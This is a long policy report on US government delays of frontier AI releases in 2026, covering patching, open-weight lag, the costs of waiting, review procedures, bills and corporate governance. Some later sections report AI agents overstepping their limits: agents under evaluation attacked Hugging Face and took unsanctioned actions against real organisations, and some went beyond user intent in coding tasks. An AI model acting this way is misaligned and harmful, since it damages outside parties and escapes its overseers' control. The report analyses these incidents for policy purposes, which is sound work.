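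*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, cited that last number to complain that almost nothing had been patched. It also objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust figures whose details the company would not release, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers and the industry's convention is to wait 90 days. The company expected many more patches within that period and thought its count missed some that maintainers had made quietly. But outsiders still can't check the totals, and Mozilla's result is only weak evidence against Schneier's claim about other models.

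The low number of patches matters more for the government's delays than the high number of discoveries. Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some overworked maintainers asked the company to report bugs more slowly. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. A partner that found a serious flaw on the first day might just have had a patch by the end, but users would still have had to install it. A delay of that length can help a large company fix its own systems, but it is too short to do much for software that depends on volunteers.

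Software can also be fixed without limiting a model to a restricted list. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. The severity of those flaws isn't stated, so the two patch counts are not comparable, but they suggest that giving more defenders a decent model may sometimes achieve more than giving a few defenders the best one.

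Less is known about public agencies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House was able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities before the limited release. Trump's June order also provided for an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is not publicly known whether any agency used the 13 days to repair a system.

### Two weeks out of a lead of several months

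Delaying an American model achieves less if a comparable open-weight model is about to appear, because anyone can then remove that model's safeguards and use the same abilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

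Both delays were short compared with the four to seven months before open-weight models might catch up. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 took up 6% to 11% of that time, and the 18-day order to Anthropic took up 8% to 15%.

These percentages are uncertain because AISI measured how long open-weight models took to match systems released by February 2026. Neither open-weight model in the study had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the lag might not predict how quickly others would match it. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. If open-weight models are a year behind the newest systems, the June delays used only 4% to 5% of that lead. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, which would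 make the lead shorter.

The percentages also don't show who loses the time. Suppose an open-weight equivalent of GPT-5.6 will appear on January 1, 2027, whatever OpenAI does. Organisations in the preview then get 189 days to prepare with GPT-5.6's help, and everyone else gets 176. For 13 days, preview members could use the model while most attackers could not, but defenders outside the preview had 13 fewer days to prepare with it. That may be a good trade if the members run the software that matters most. The order to Anthropic was a worse trade, because for its first two weeks even the vetted security teams using Mythos 5 lost access.

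A delay might also push back the January date, if open-weight developers train their models on the answers of American models and have to wait for those answers. The date would probably move by no more than the length of the delay.

For those 13 days, the preview kept a substantial improvement in hacking ability from attackers. OpenAI tested both models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks within two hours, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was already public and capable, and AISI counted its advance in hacking ability among the largest it had seen.

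### The costs of waiting

The order harmed Anthropic's customers most abruptly, because they lost access to both models that evening. The models had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model after six months would break many more products.

The delay made OpenAI's customers wait for a cheaper product. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have switched everything to Terra on June 26 would have paid about $65,000 extra by July 9. This is an upper estimate because it accepts OpenAI's claim and assumes an immediate switch.

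The approved lists left out most of the people who defend computer networks. Only about 20 organisations took part in the GPT-5.6 preview. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, among Glasswing's founding members. A county hospital was unlikely to be on such a list. It still benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, and Anthropic's scan covered projects that had no access to the model. But Microsoft won't find the mistakes in the hospital's own network, so the hospital needs a model it can use to find them.

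Safeguards can shut out the same people after release. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking too much is also a security risk, because it can stop defenders from testing their systems while attackers turn to other tools. A government that demands stricter safeguards as a condition of release should consider that risk too.

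Foreign users had the longest wait. On July 9 Mythos 5 was still restricted to a small set of American organisations, and Anthropic's international Glasswing partners had no access. A bank in Frankfurt may run the same vulnerable software as one in New York, and a flaw left unpatched in one country gives attackers a way into companies that operate in both.

Neither company appears to have published a figure for lost revenue. Multiplying the days of delay by a company's daily sales would greatly overstate the loss, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 and Anthropic kept selling its older models. The loss is what customers would have spent on the new models and didn't spend on older ones instead, plus later revenue from any customers who left for good.

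How much the delays helped the companies' rivals depended partly on luck. While Fable 5 was unavailable, its closest American competitor, GPT-5.6, was also waiting for approval. Fable 5 returned on July 1, eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Chinese developers could gain more in the long run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is much weaker, but a foreign business worried about another order from Washington may accept that to get a model nobody can switch off. The number of businesses that have done so is unknown.

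Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, has long opposed rules that make developers ask permission before releasing a product. Critics like him would rather the government pursue people who cause harm. They would object that in June officials kept a useful tool from millions of honest users because a few might abuse it, and that the benefits people miss when they never get a product are easy to overlook.

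Something Altman said on July 9 comes close to answering Chilson's objection, though he wasn't replying to it. He said that a developer that wants broad access to a powerful model has to be confident in its safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". He approved of government testing as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick". A better answer is that police rarely catch anonymous hackers in other countries, and a prosecution two years later does nothing for a hospital that had to turn patients away. That is a good reason to test a model before release, but a weaker reason to make the public wait, since officials can often test while the developer is still preparing its launch. Chilson's objection is stronger against the order to Anthropic, which took away a product that people were already using.

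### What a release delay cannot reach

OpenAI's researchers were using GPT-5.6 while the public waited for it. During internal testing, average daily use per active researcher, measured in output, was more than twice the highest level OpenAI had seen with GPT-5.5. The researchers used the model to run experiments and improve training systems as part of their work on OpenAI's next models. Delaying general release doesn't stop this internal use, and it lengthens the period in which the developer has a tool that its customers don't.

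Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. On July 11, two days after GPT-5.6's public release, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI found on July 20 that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability.

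No customer was involved in this incident, so delaying the release of GPT-5.6 longer would not have prevented it. Tighter containment of the test might have helped. OpenAI had seen a milder version of the problem before the launch. It reported in the system card that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely.

Government testers had trouble too. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do without those filters. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events AISI identified in an evaluation that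 began on July 25, and that another laboratory's models were responsible for the rest.

Delays exist partly to allow more testing of this kind, so a longer delay can increase the danger if the tests are badly contained. The remedy is better containment, since skipping the tests would not make the model safer. A government that asks for another month of testing should also ask where the tests will run and who can stop them.

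### What would show that a delay worked

Good evidence that a delay helped would connect something people did during the wait with less harm afterwards. For patching, partners could list the serious flaws that the new model found after June 26 and older models had missed, then count how many were fixed by July 9. Glasswing's figures are the closest available evidence, but they end on May 22, before either delay began. They also cover patches that maintainers have issued, and attackers can still exploit a patched flaw on any machine where the update hasn't been installed.

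An independent tester could judge the repairs made during a delay by running the same attacks against the safeguards at its start and end. OpenAI reported that one jailbreak's success rate fell from 10% to zero, but this is the developer's own evidence about a single attack, which it may have blocked before the delay began. CAISI came closer by testing Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of those tests.

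Misuse after release is harder to interpret. Both companies monitor accounts for signs of hacking and could publish how many attempts they stopped, but no such count for either model's first weeks back appears to be public. A low count might mean that the safeguards discouraged attackers, or that attackers were using other models. The absence of a disaster after July 9 also proves little, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on June 26.

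The patch count would be the easiest of these to collect, because officials were approving the preview's participants one by one and could have asked each to keep a tally.

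## Making a delay procedure fair and open to challenge

Many critics of the June delays agreed that powerful models need testing but objected to the way officials went about it. No company knew in advance what it had to prove, how long officials could take or whom it could ask to overturn a decision.

### What the critics objected to

Brad Carson called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque." That complaint covers at least six faults, and each would need its own remedy.

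The most basic problem was the lack of a published standard. In *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, the former White House adviser Dean Ball argued that Trump's June order had created a licensing system in practice and that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thought the administration didn't know either. (The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views.) Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. They cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 weeks before they finished their unpublished framework. But the approvals support his main complaint, since outsiders still can't tell what test either model passed.

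According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an unnamed official offered a rough threshold, saying that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. The official did not explain how anyone would measure capability.

Officials also gave few reasons. In his June 12 letter, Lutnick claimed there was an unacceptable risk but gave no facts to support this, and the request to OpenAI is still unpublished.

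Neither delay had a deadline. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, on the day of the order, an official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition sooner. Lutnick's letter lifting the order recorded promises by Anthropic, which suggests that the condition for ending the order had changed.

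When several agencies are involved, one could forbid what another had accepted. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who said that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days before its release. If they are right, that approval protected Anthropic for three days.

Officials also approved individual customers, through the list attached to Lutnick's second letter and, by Altman's account, during the GPT-5.6 preview. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* cites a CNBC report that a new mechanism might let the White House decide which companies get early access to the most advanced models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, and said companies still decide their timing and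 extent. This denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Choosing customers by name also makes favouritism easy, and it is hard to detect because a security firm left off the list may never learn whether officials rejected it or OpenAI never proposed it.

Finally, neither company could appeal to anyone outside the dispute. Anthropic had to negotiate with the people who had issued the order, and relations were bad. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials were irritated that the company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". An independent reviewer could have considered whether the expert was right.

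### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration argues that it had to act quickly after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If a jailbreak really helps attackers, each day of access matters, and publishing a full explanation could teach the technique to more people. Security experts told The Irish Times that fixing this type of problem would take weeks and that new ones could still appear. A hearing before the shutdown would have left the model available in the meantime.

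If officials were right about the danger, they had good reason to act before explaining themselves, but that doesn't explain why they set no date for reconsidering the order or why they could not show Anthropic the evidence in confidence. Acting in haste also had drawbacks. Sources told Axios that the government had used a blunt instrument when it needed a scalpel, and a critic quoted by Fortune warned that the directive could make laboratories less open with officials about their models. The government depends on that openness for early warnings.

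### Three reviews that run on a clock

American regulators already put companies' risky activities on hold while reviewing them, and in several fields Congress or the regulator has set time limits.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 312.40 of the FDA's regulations, the trial may start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency orders a *clinical hold*. The FDA can also clear the trial earlier, or stop one already running. Section 312.42 lists the grounds for a hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, and an application with too little information to judge the risk.

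FDA officials must try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless participants are in immediate and serious danger. The director of the responsible division can give the order by telephone with a brief explanation, but must send a full written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. A company that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider. The hold has no maximum length, so a company that can't satisfy the FDA may wait indefinitely.

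The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It has 45 days from accepting the companies' notice to complete a first review. An investigation can take another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. A full case can therefore take up to 105 days without the extension, but companies that run out of time often withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the time limits.

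CFIUS also has to handle secret evidence. Congress barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit allowed a company to challenge the procedure behind one. President Obama had ordered the Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a constitutional right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. The same approach would have let officials keep a dangerous technique secret when they issued the June 12 order, while telling Anthropic the rest of their case.

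The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If the agency that takes the case asks for more information, the companies normally have to wait until 30 days after they supply it, and gathering it can take months. Each agency must have a senior official who is not working on the case hear complaints that such a request is excessive.

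When the waiting period for a merger ends, the agency must either persuade a judge to block the deal or let the companies close it. Of the three reviews, this one puts the heaviest burden on the government. It also suits a dispute about competition better than an emergency, since companies are unlikely to hurt anyone while they wait another month to merge, as they have agreed to do.

### GPT-5.6 under the drug rules

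Suppose the clinical-hold rules had covered a model's general release, and OpenAI had applied on June 26, the day Semafor reported the start of the limited release. If both sides had used all the time allowed in the table, the case would have run as follows.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI | Submits its test results, safeguards and launch plan |
| July 26 | The official in charge | Clears the launch or orders a hold; if the official does neither, OpenAI may launch |
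| August 25 | The official in charge | Sends full written reasons for a hold ordered on July 26 |
| August 25 | OpenAI | Answers every point the same day |
| September 24 | The official in charge | Lifts the hold or explains why it continues |

The actual wait lasted 13 days. Under the drug rules, it could have lasted 90 without anyone missing a deadline. OpenAI could have shortened that wait by replying to the brief explanation that comes with a hold, and officials could still have cleared the model on July 7. But the rules would have helped OpenAI mainly by requiring written reasons, giving it a right to launch if officials stayed silent, and making one official responsible for the decision.

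To launch on June 26, OpenAI would have had to apply by May 27, a week before the private teams began attacking its safeguards, so officials would have been reviewing unfinished work. The FDA gets around this problem by letting a company add a new trial plan to an application already in effect. The company can start the new trial without another 30-day wait once it has submitted the plan and an ethics board has approved it. A similar rule could let a developer block a newly found jailbreak without restarting the review.

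It is harder to say who the official would have been, because several agencies shared the work in June. CAISI's director would be a natural choice, but Ball wrote that senior officials had fired a new head of the centre within days of hiring him. A review body with too few experts could meet a 30-day deadline only by approving models with little scrutiny or by ordering holds to get more time.

The comparison with drugs also has a more basic problem. A clinical hold stops an experiment on a limited number of volunteers. To sell the drug, the company needs a separate approval, and for a standard new drug the FDA usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application. OpenAI's preview is like the trial and general release is like the sale, so using the 30-day clock for general release would apply the FDA's quick procedure to a decision that takes much longer for drugs.

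Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to the risk, and doctors can watch them for side effects, whereas a hospital attacked with the help of a model never gave its consent. Officials would have to predict what strangers will do with the model, and a small preview among trusted companies can't show them that. A rule that treats officials' silence as approval is much riskier for an open-weight model than for GPT-5.6, because if they miss the deadline and the model is released, nobody can recall it.

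Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, uses the drug analogy to argue that laboratories should develop models freely and face strict tests only before release. Testing only before release works for most drugs because a compound kept in a laboratory is no danger to the public. But an AI model can do harm before it is released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

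### What Amodei and Altman asked for

Amodei's November 30 proposals would extend government control to that earlier stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

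The last principle would let the government block a model's training or deployment if the model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Officials did not use such a power over training in June.

The speed limit is a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. A fixed wait for every developer leaves officials less room for favouritism than the power to block a particular model. But unless a law limits the extensions and requires reasons for them, the wait could become as open-ended as the June order.

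Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that an agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company would at least know in advance whether the rules applied to it.

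Deciding whether a covered model should pass would be harder. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. If he's right, a published standard can fail in the opposite way to the June practice, because a developer may satisfy it on paper without becoming safer.

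Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from negligence suits. Federal clearance would therefore be less final than CFIUS clearance, which normally protects a deal from being reopened.

Altman and Brockman's essay of the same day is mainly about the standard. OpenAI proposes to base the capability thresholds on other evaluations and, mainly, on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mostly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

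A developer can publish a model's perplexity and an outsider can check it, provided every company uses the same text and method. But perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can break into a network, so it would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Altman and Brockman also accept that applying the standards will take some judgement, but they don't propose an agency to make those judgements.

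### Whether approval would protect the biggest companies

In August, David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI adviser, attacked an earlier version of these ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. He said that models would wait in line for a test, that the FDA and FAA take years to approve new products, and that China would win. He also predicted "pure regulatory capture", in which regulated companies end up controlling the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him.

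Sacks is right that a queue can work like a ban for a company that is running out of money. But clinical trials take up much of the time needed to bring a drug to market, and the FDA's 30-day rule shows that an agency can run a quick review with approval by default. Congress could copy that rule. It would also have to prevent officials from prolonging the review with repeated requests for information, as they can in merger reviews.

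According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects laboratories with "armies of lawyers" to end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out newcomers.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework partly address this, because a start-up far below $500 million in revenue would have no obligations. A fast-growing challenger would still face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. But the informal system also favours incumbents. Established developers could comment on the government's draft framework, while a newcomer can't read the final version. Published rules would give the newcomer something to comply with or challenge in court, and would partly address Le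 Pogam's worry about unchecked officials.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the leading bill that includes a power to stop models in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical article in the newsletter Amuse on X, describes the bill's terms. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

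Under this continuing supervision, a developer would not need an official's approval for each release. Officials could intervene under section 8, which allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A developer could seek administrative review. Courts could review provisional orders only within limits, but developers could still bring constitutional claims. On the public evidence, the jailbreak that worried officials in June would probably not have met section 8's test.

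Amuse, an account on X, worries that too few organisations would qualify as verifiers, so a developer might wait months for an appointment and never learn why it failed. The bill's sponsors foresaw some of this and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the market for verifiers every year. OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the bill, which will not reassure people who suspect that incumbents are writing the rules.

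Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and considers outside audits insufficient. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would need no timetable for approvals.

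Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House after the midterms. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin, who favours regulation, sees signs that narrower measures, including mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", could win that much support.

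### The accord and the task force

The administration has so far preferred commitments to legislation. The White House accord of September 29 sets out voluntary safety principles that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026). The companies' new outside auditors might find a reason to hold a model back, but the accord gives officials no new power to do so and developers no protection against another informal request. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by retreating from its voluntary commitments, InfoCom reported.

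Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is meant to build on the accord. Its report must cover standards for advanced models, cybersecurity and civil liberties, as well as the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. Clayton has mentioned the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples to follow.

Some of the task force's members have a stake in the earlier disputes. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair, and Defense Secretary Hegseth is a member. Sacks takes part from outside government. They know the subject, but a company that has fought with them may doubt that they will propose a way to appeal decisions like their own. Trahan criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

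Clayton has shown the most interest in incident reports. On October 17 he said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that developers are responsible for what their products do. He cited tests between May and August in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk reports that he gave this as a reason to consider mandatory reports.

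A duty to report could improve the evidence for a delay, though it would not by itself let anyone delay a model. A common form and a fixed channel could at least let the developer and the officials start from the same facts, which they did not do in June. The task force's 120 days end on February 1, 2027, about four weeks after the new Congress convenes.

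## Public-benefit ownership as a source of leverage

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. In each company, a body with a public mission chooses some or all of the directors. Someone who wants a release delayed can therefore try to work through the company's own rules, without a new law or a federal order. Two state governments helped write OpenAI's rules.

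### OpenAI's Foundation and its special shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm, which it proposed in 2024 to remove from the nonprofit's oversight. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped this plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 it reorganised its shares in a recapitalisation that made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control.

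The Foundation's ordinary shares gave it about 26% of OpenAI, worth some $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and the power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.

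### What OpenAI promised the states

OpenAI set out its commitments to California in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained very similar terms.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the most direct power over releases. According to Fortune (2025), it has four members and is chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Because the committee oversees development as well as deployment, it formally has the power to stop a dangerous test inside the company, which a hold on general release can't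 do.

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule doesn't always favour delay. A director could believe that releasing GPT-5.6 sooner would serve humanity by helping people defend their networks, as OpenAI argued in June. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security questions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring.

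The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the Class N shares' rights, or moving the headquarters out of the state. It must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter. But none of these terms requires OpenAI to tell either state about a coming release, so an attorney general who wanted to object would have to learn of it by asking at a meeting or from the news.

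### Why the attorneys general could ask

American states supervise charities partly because a charity has no shareholders to protect its assets. California's charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The office of Attorney General Kathy Jennings described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

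The recapitalisation changed what the nonprofit owned and controlled, so both officials had grounds to challenge it in court. OpenAI accepted their conditions, and the officials agreed not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

The attorneys general can no longer threaten to block that deal, but they can enforce the promises. Disputes under the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, California could ask a judge to restore it. The state would have a much weaker case if the committee had reviewed a model and approved it, because the agreement leaves that judgement to the committee.

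### What Anthropic's trust can do

No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general have no comparable leverage over it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* describes the Trust's powers as Anthropic disclosed them to investors. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, but it cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It has no share in the profits and generally doesn't vote on other shareholder matters.

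None of those powers lets the Trust stop a release itself. Trustees who opposed a launch would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and wait for the new board to act. That might change the company's policy over a year, but it is a poor way to stop a launch planned for next week.

The founders can also limit the Trust's influence. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company they control, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

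Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may matter more when the government asks for a delay. The company has warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if that hurts the share price in the short term. Its directors could agree to a delay without having to show that it would be profitable. This status doesn't require them to comply, and it makes compliance only somewhat easier, because directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion.

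### Suing over the public benefit

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A hospital attacked with an AI model's help is materially affected, but it can't sue over how directors balance these interests, because the section gives them no duty to such outsiders.

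Only shareholders can bring that claim, and under section 367 those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

A government that accepted 5% of OpenAI could therefore sue to enforce the balance, which it can't do as an outsider. Section 367 counts shares and doesn't mention votes, so non-voting shares would apparently be enough. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion, which made 2% of OpenAI worth about $17 billion. Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its own offering, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. With a Nasdaq listing, $2 million of its shares would meet the minimum, so a government that wanted only the right to sue Anthropic wouldn't need a 5% stake.

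Winning a lawsuit would be much harder, because a court must accept a director's decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI in July and sued to stop the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have pointed to its outside testers and the jailbreak it had blocked, and it would very probably have won.

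The government would have a better chance if the directors had never seen the relevant test results, or if they stood to gain personally. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the state agreements, mentions a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, and calls this self-dealing. Those shareholdings would matter more in a suit over the contract than in one over a model release, unless the release affected Cerebras's business. Owning OpenAI shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under section 365.

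Timing is another obstacle. A shareholder suing on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so the government couldn't wait for a bad launch and then buy shares to challenge it. To stop a launch, it would also have to learn of the plan early enough to get an emergency order from a judge.

A shareholder with less than 2% of OpenAI might still be able to sue under its mission-only rule, which is in the company's charter and is stricter than the balancing duty. Section 367 sets a minimum holding only for suits to enforce the balancing duty, so the shareholder could argue that the minimum doesn't apply to a breach of the charter. That argument appears to be untested.

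### Has any of this delayed a release?

OpenAI's committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also held up models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

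Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, because he was describing in court decisions he had taken part in. But outsiders don't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The state agreements may not have caused the delays, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024, a year before OpenAI signed. The delays were also OpenAI's own choice, since the committee is part of the company and no government is known to have requested them.

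No publicly known delay came from an attorney general or from Anthropic's Trust. Anthropic announced its autumn pause as a company decision, and the Trust's part in it, if any, is not public.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of OpenAI's committee. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, four days before the attack began.

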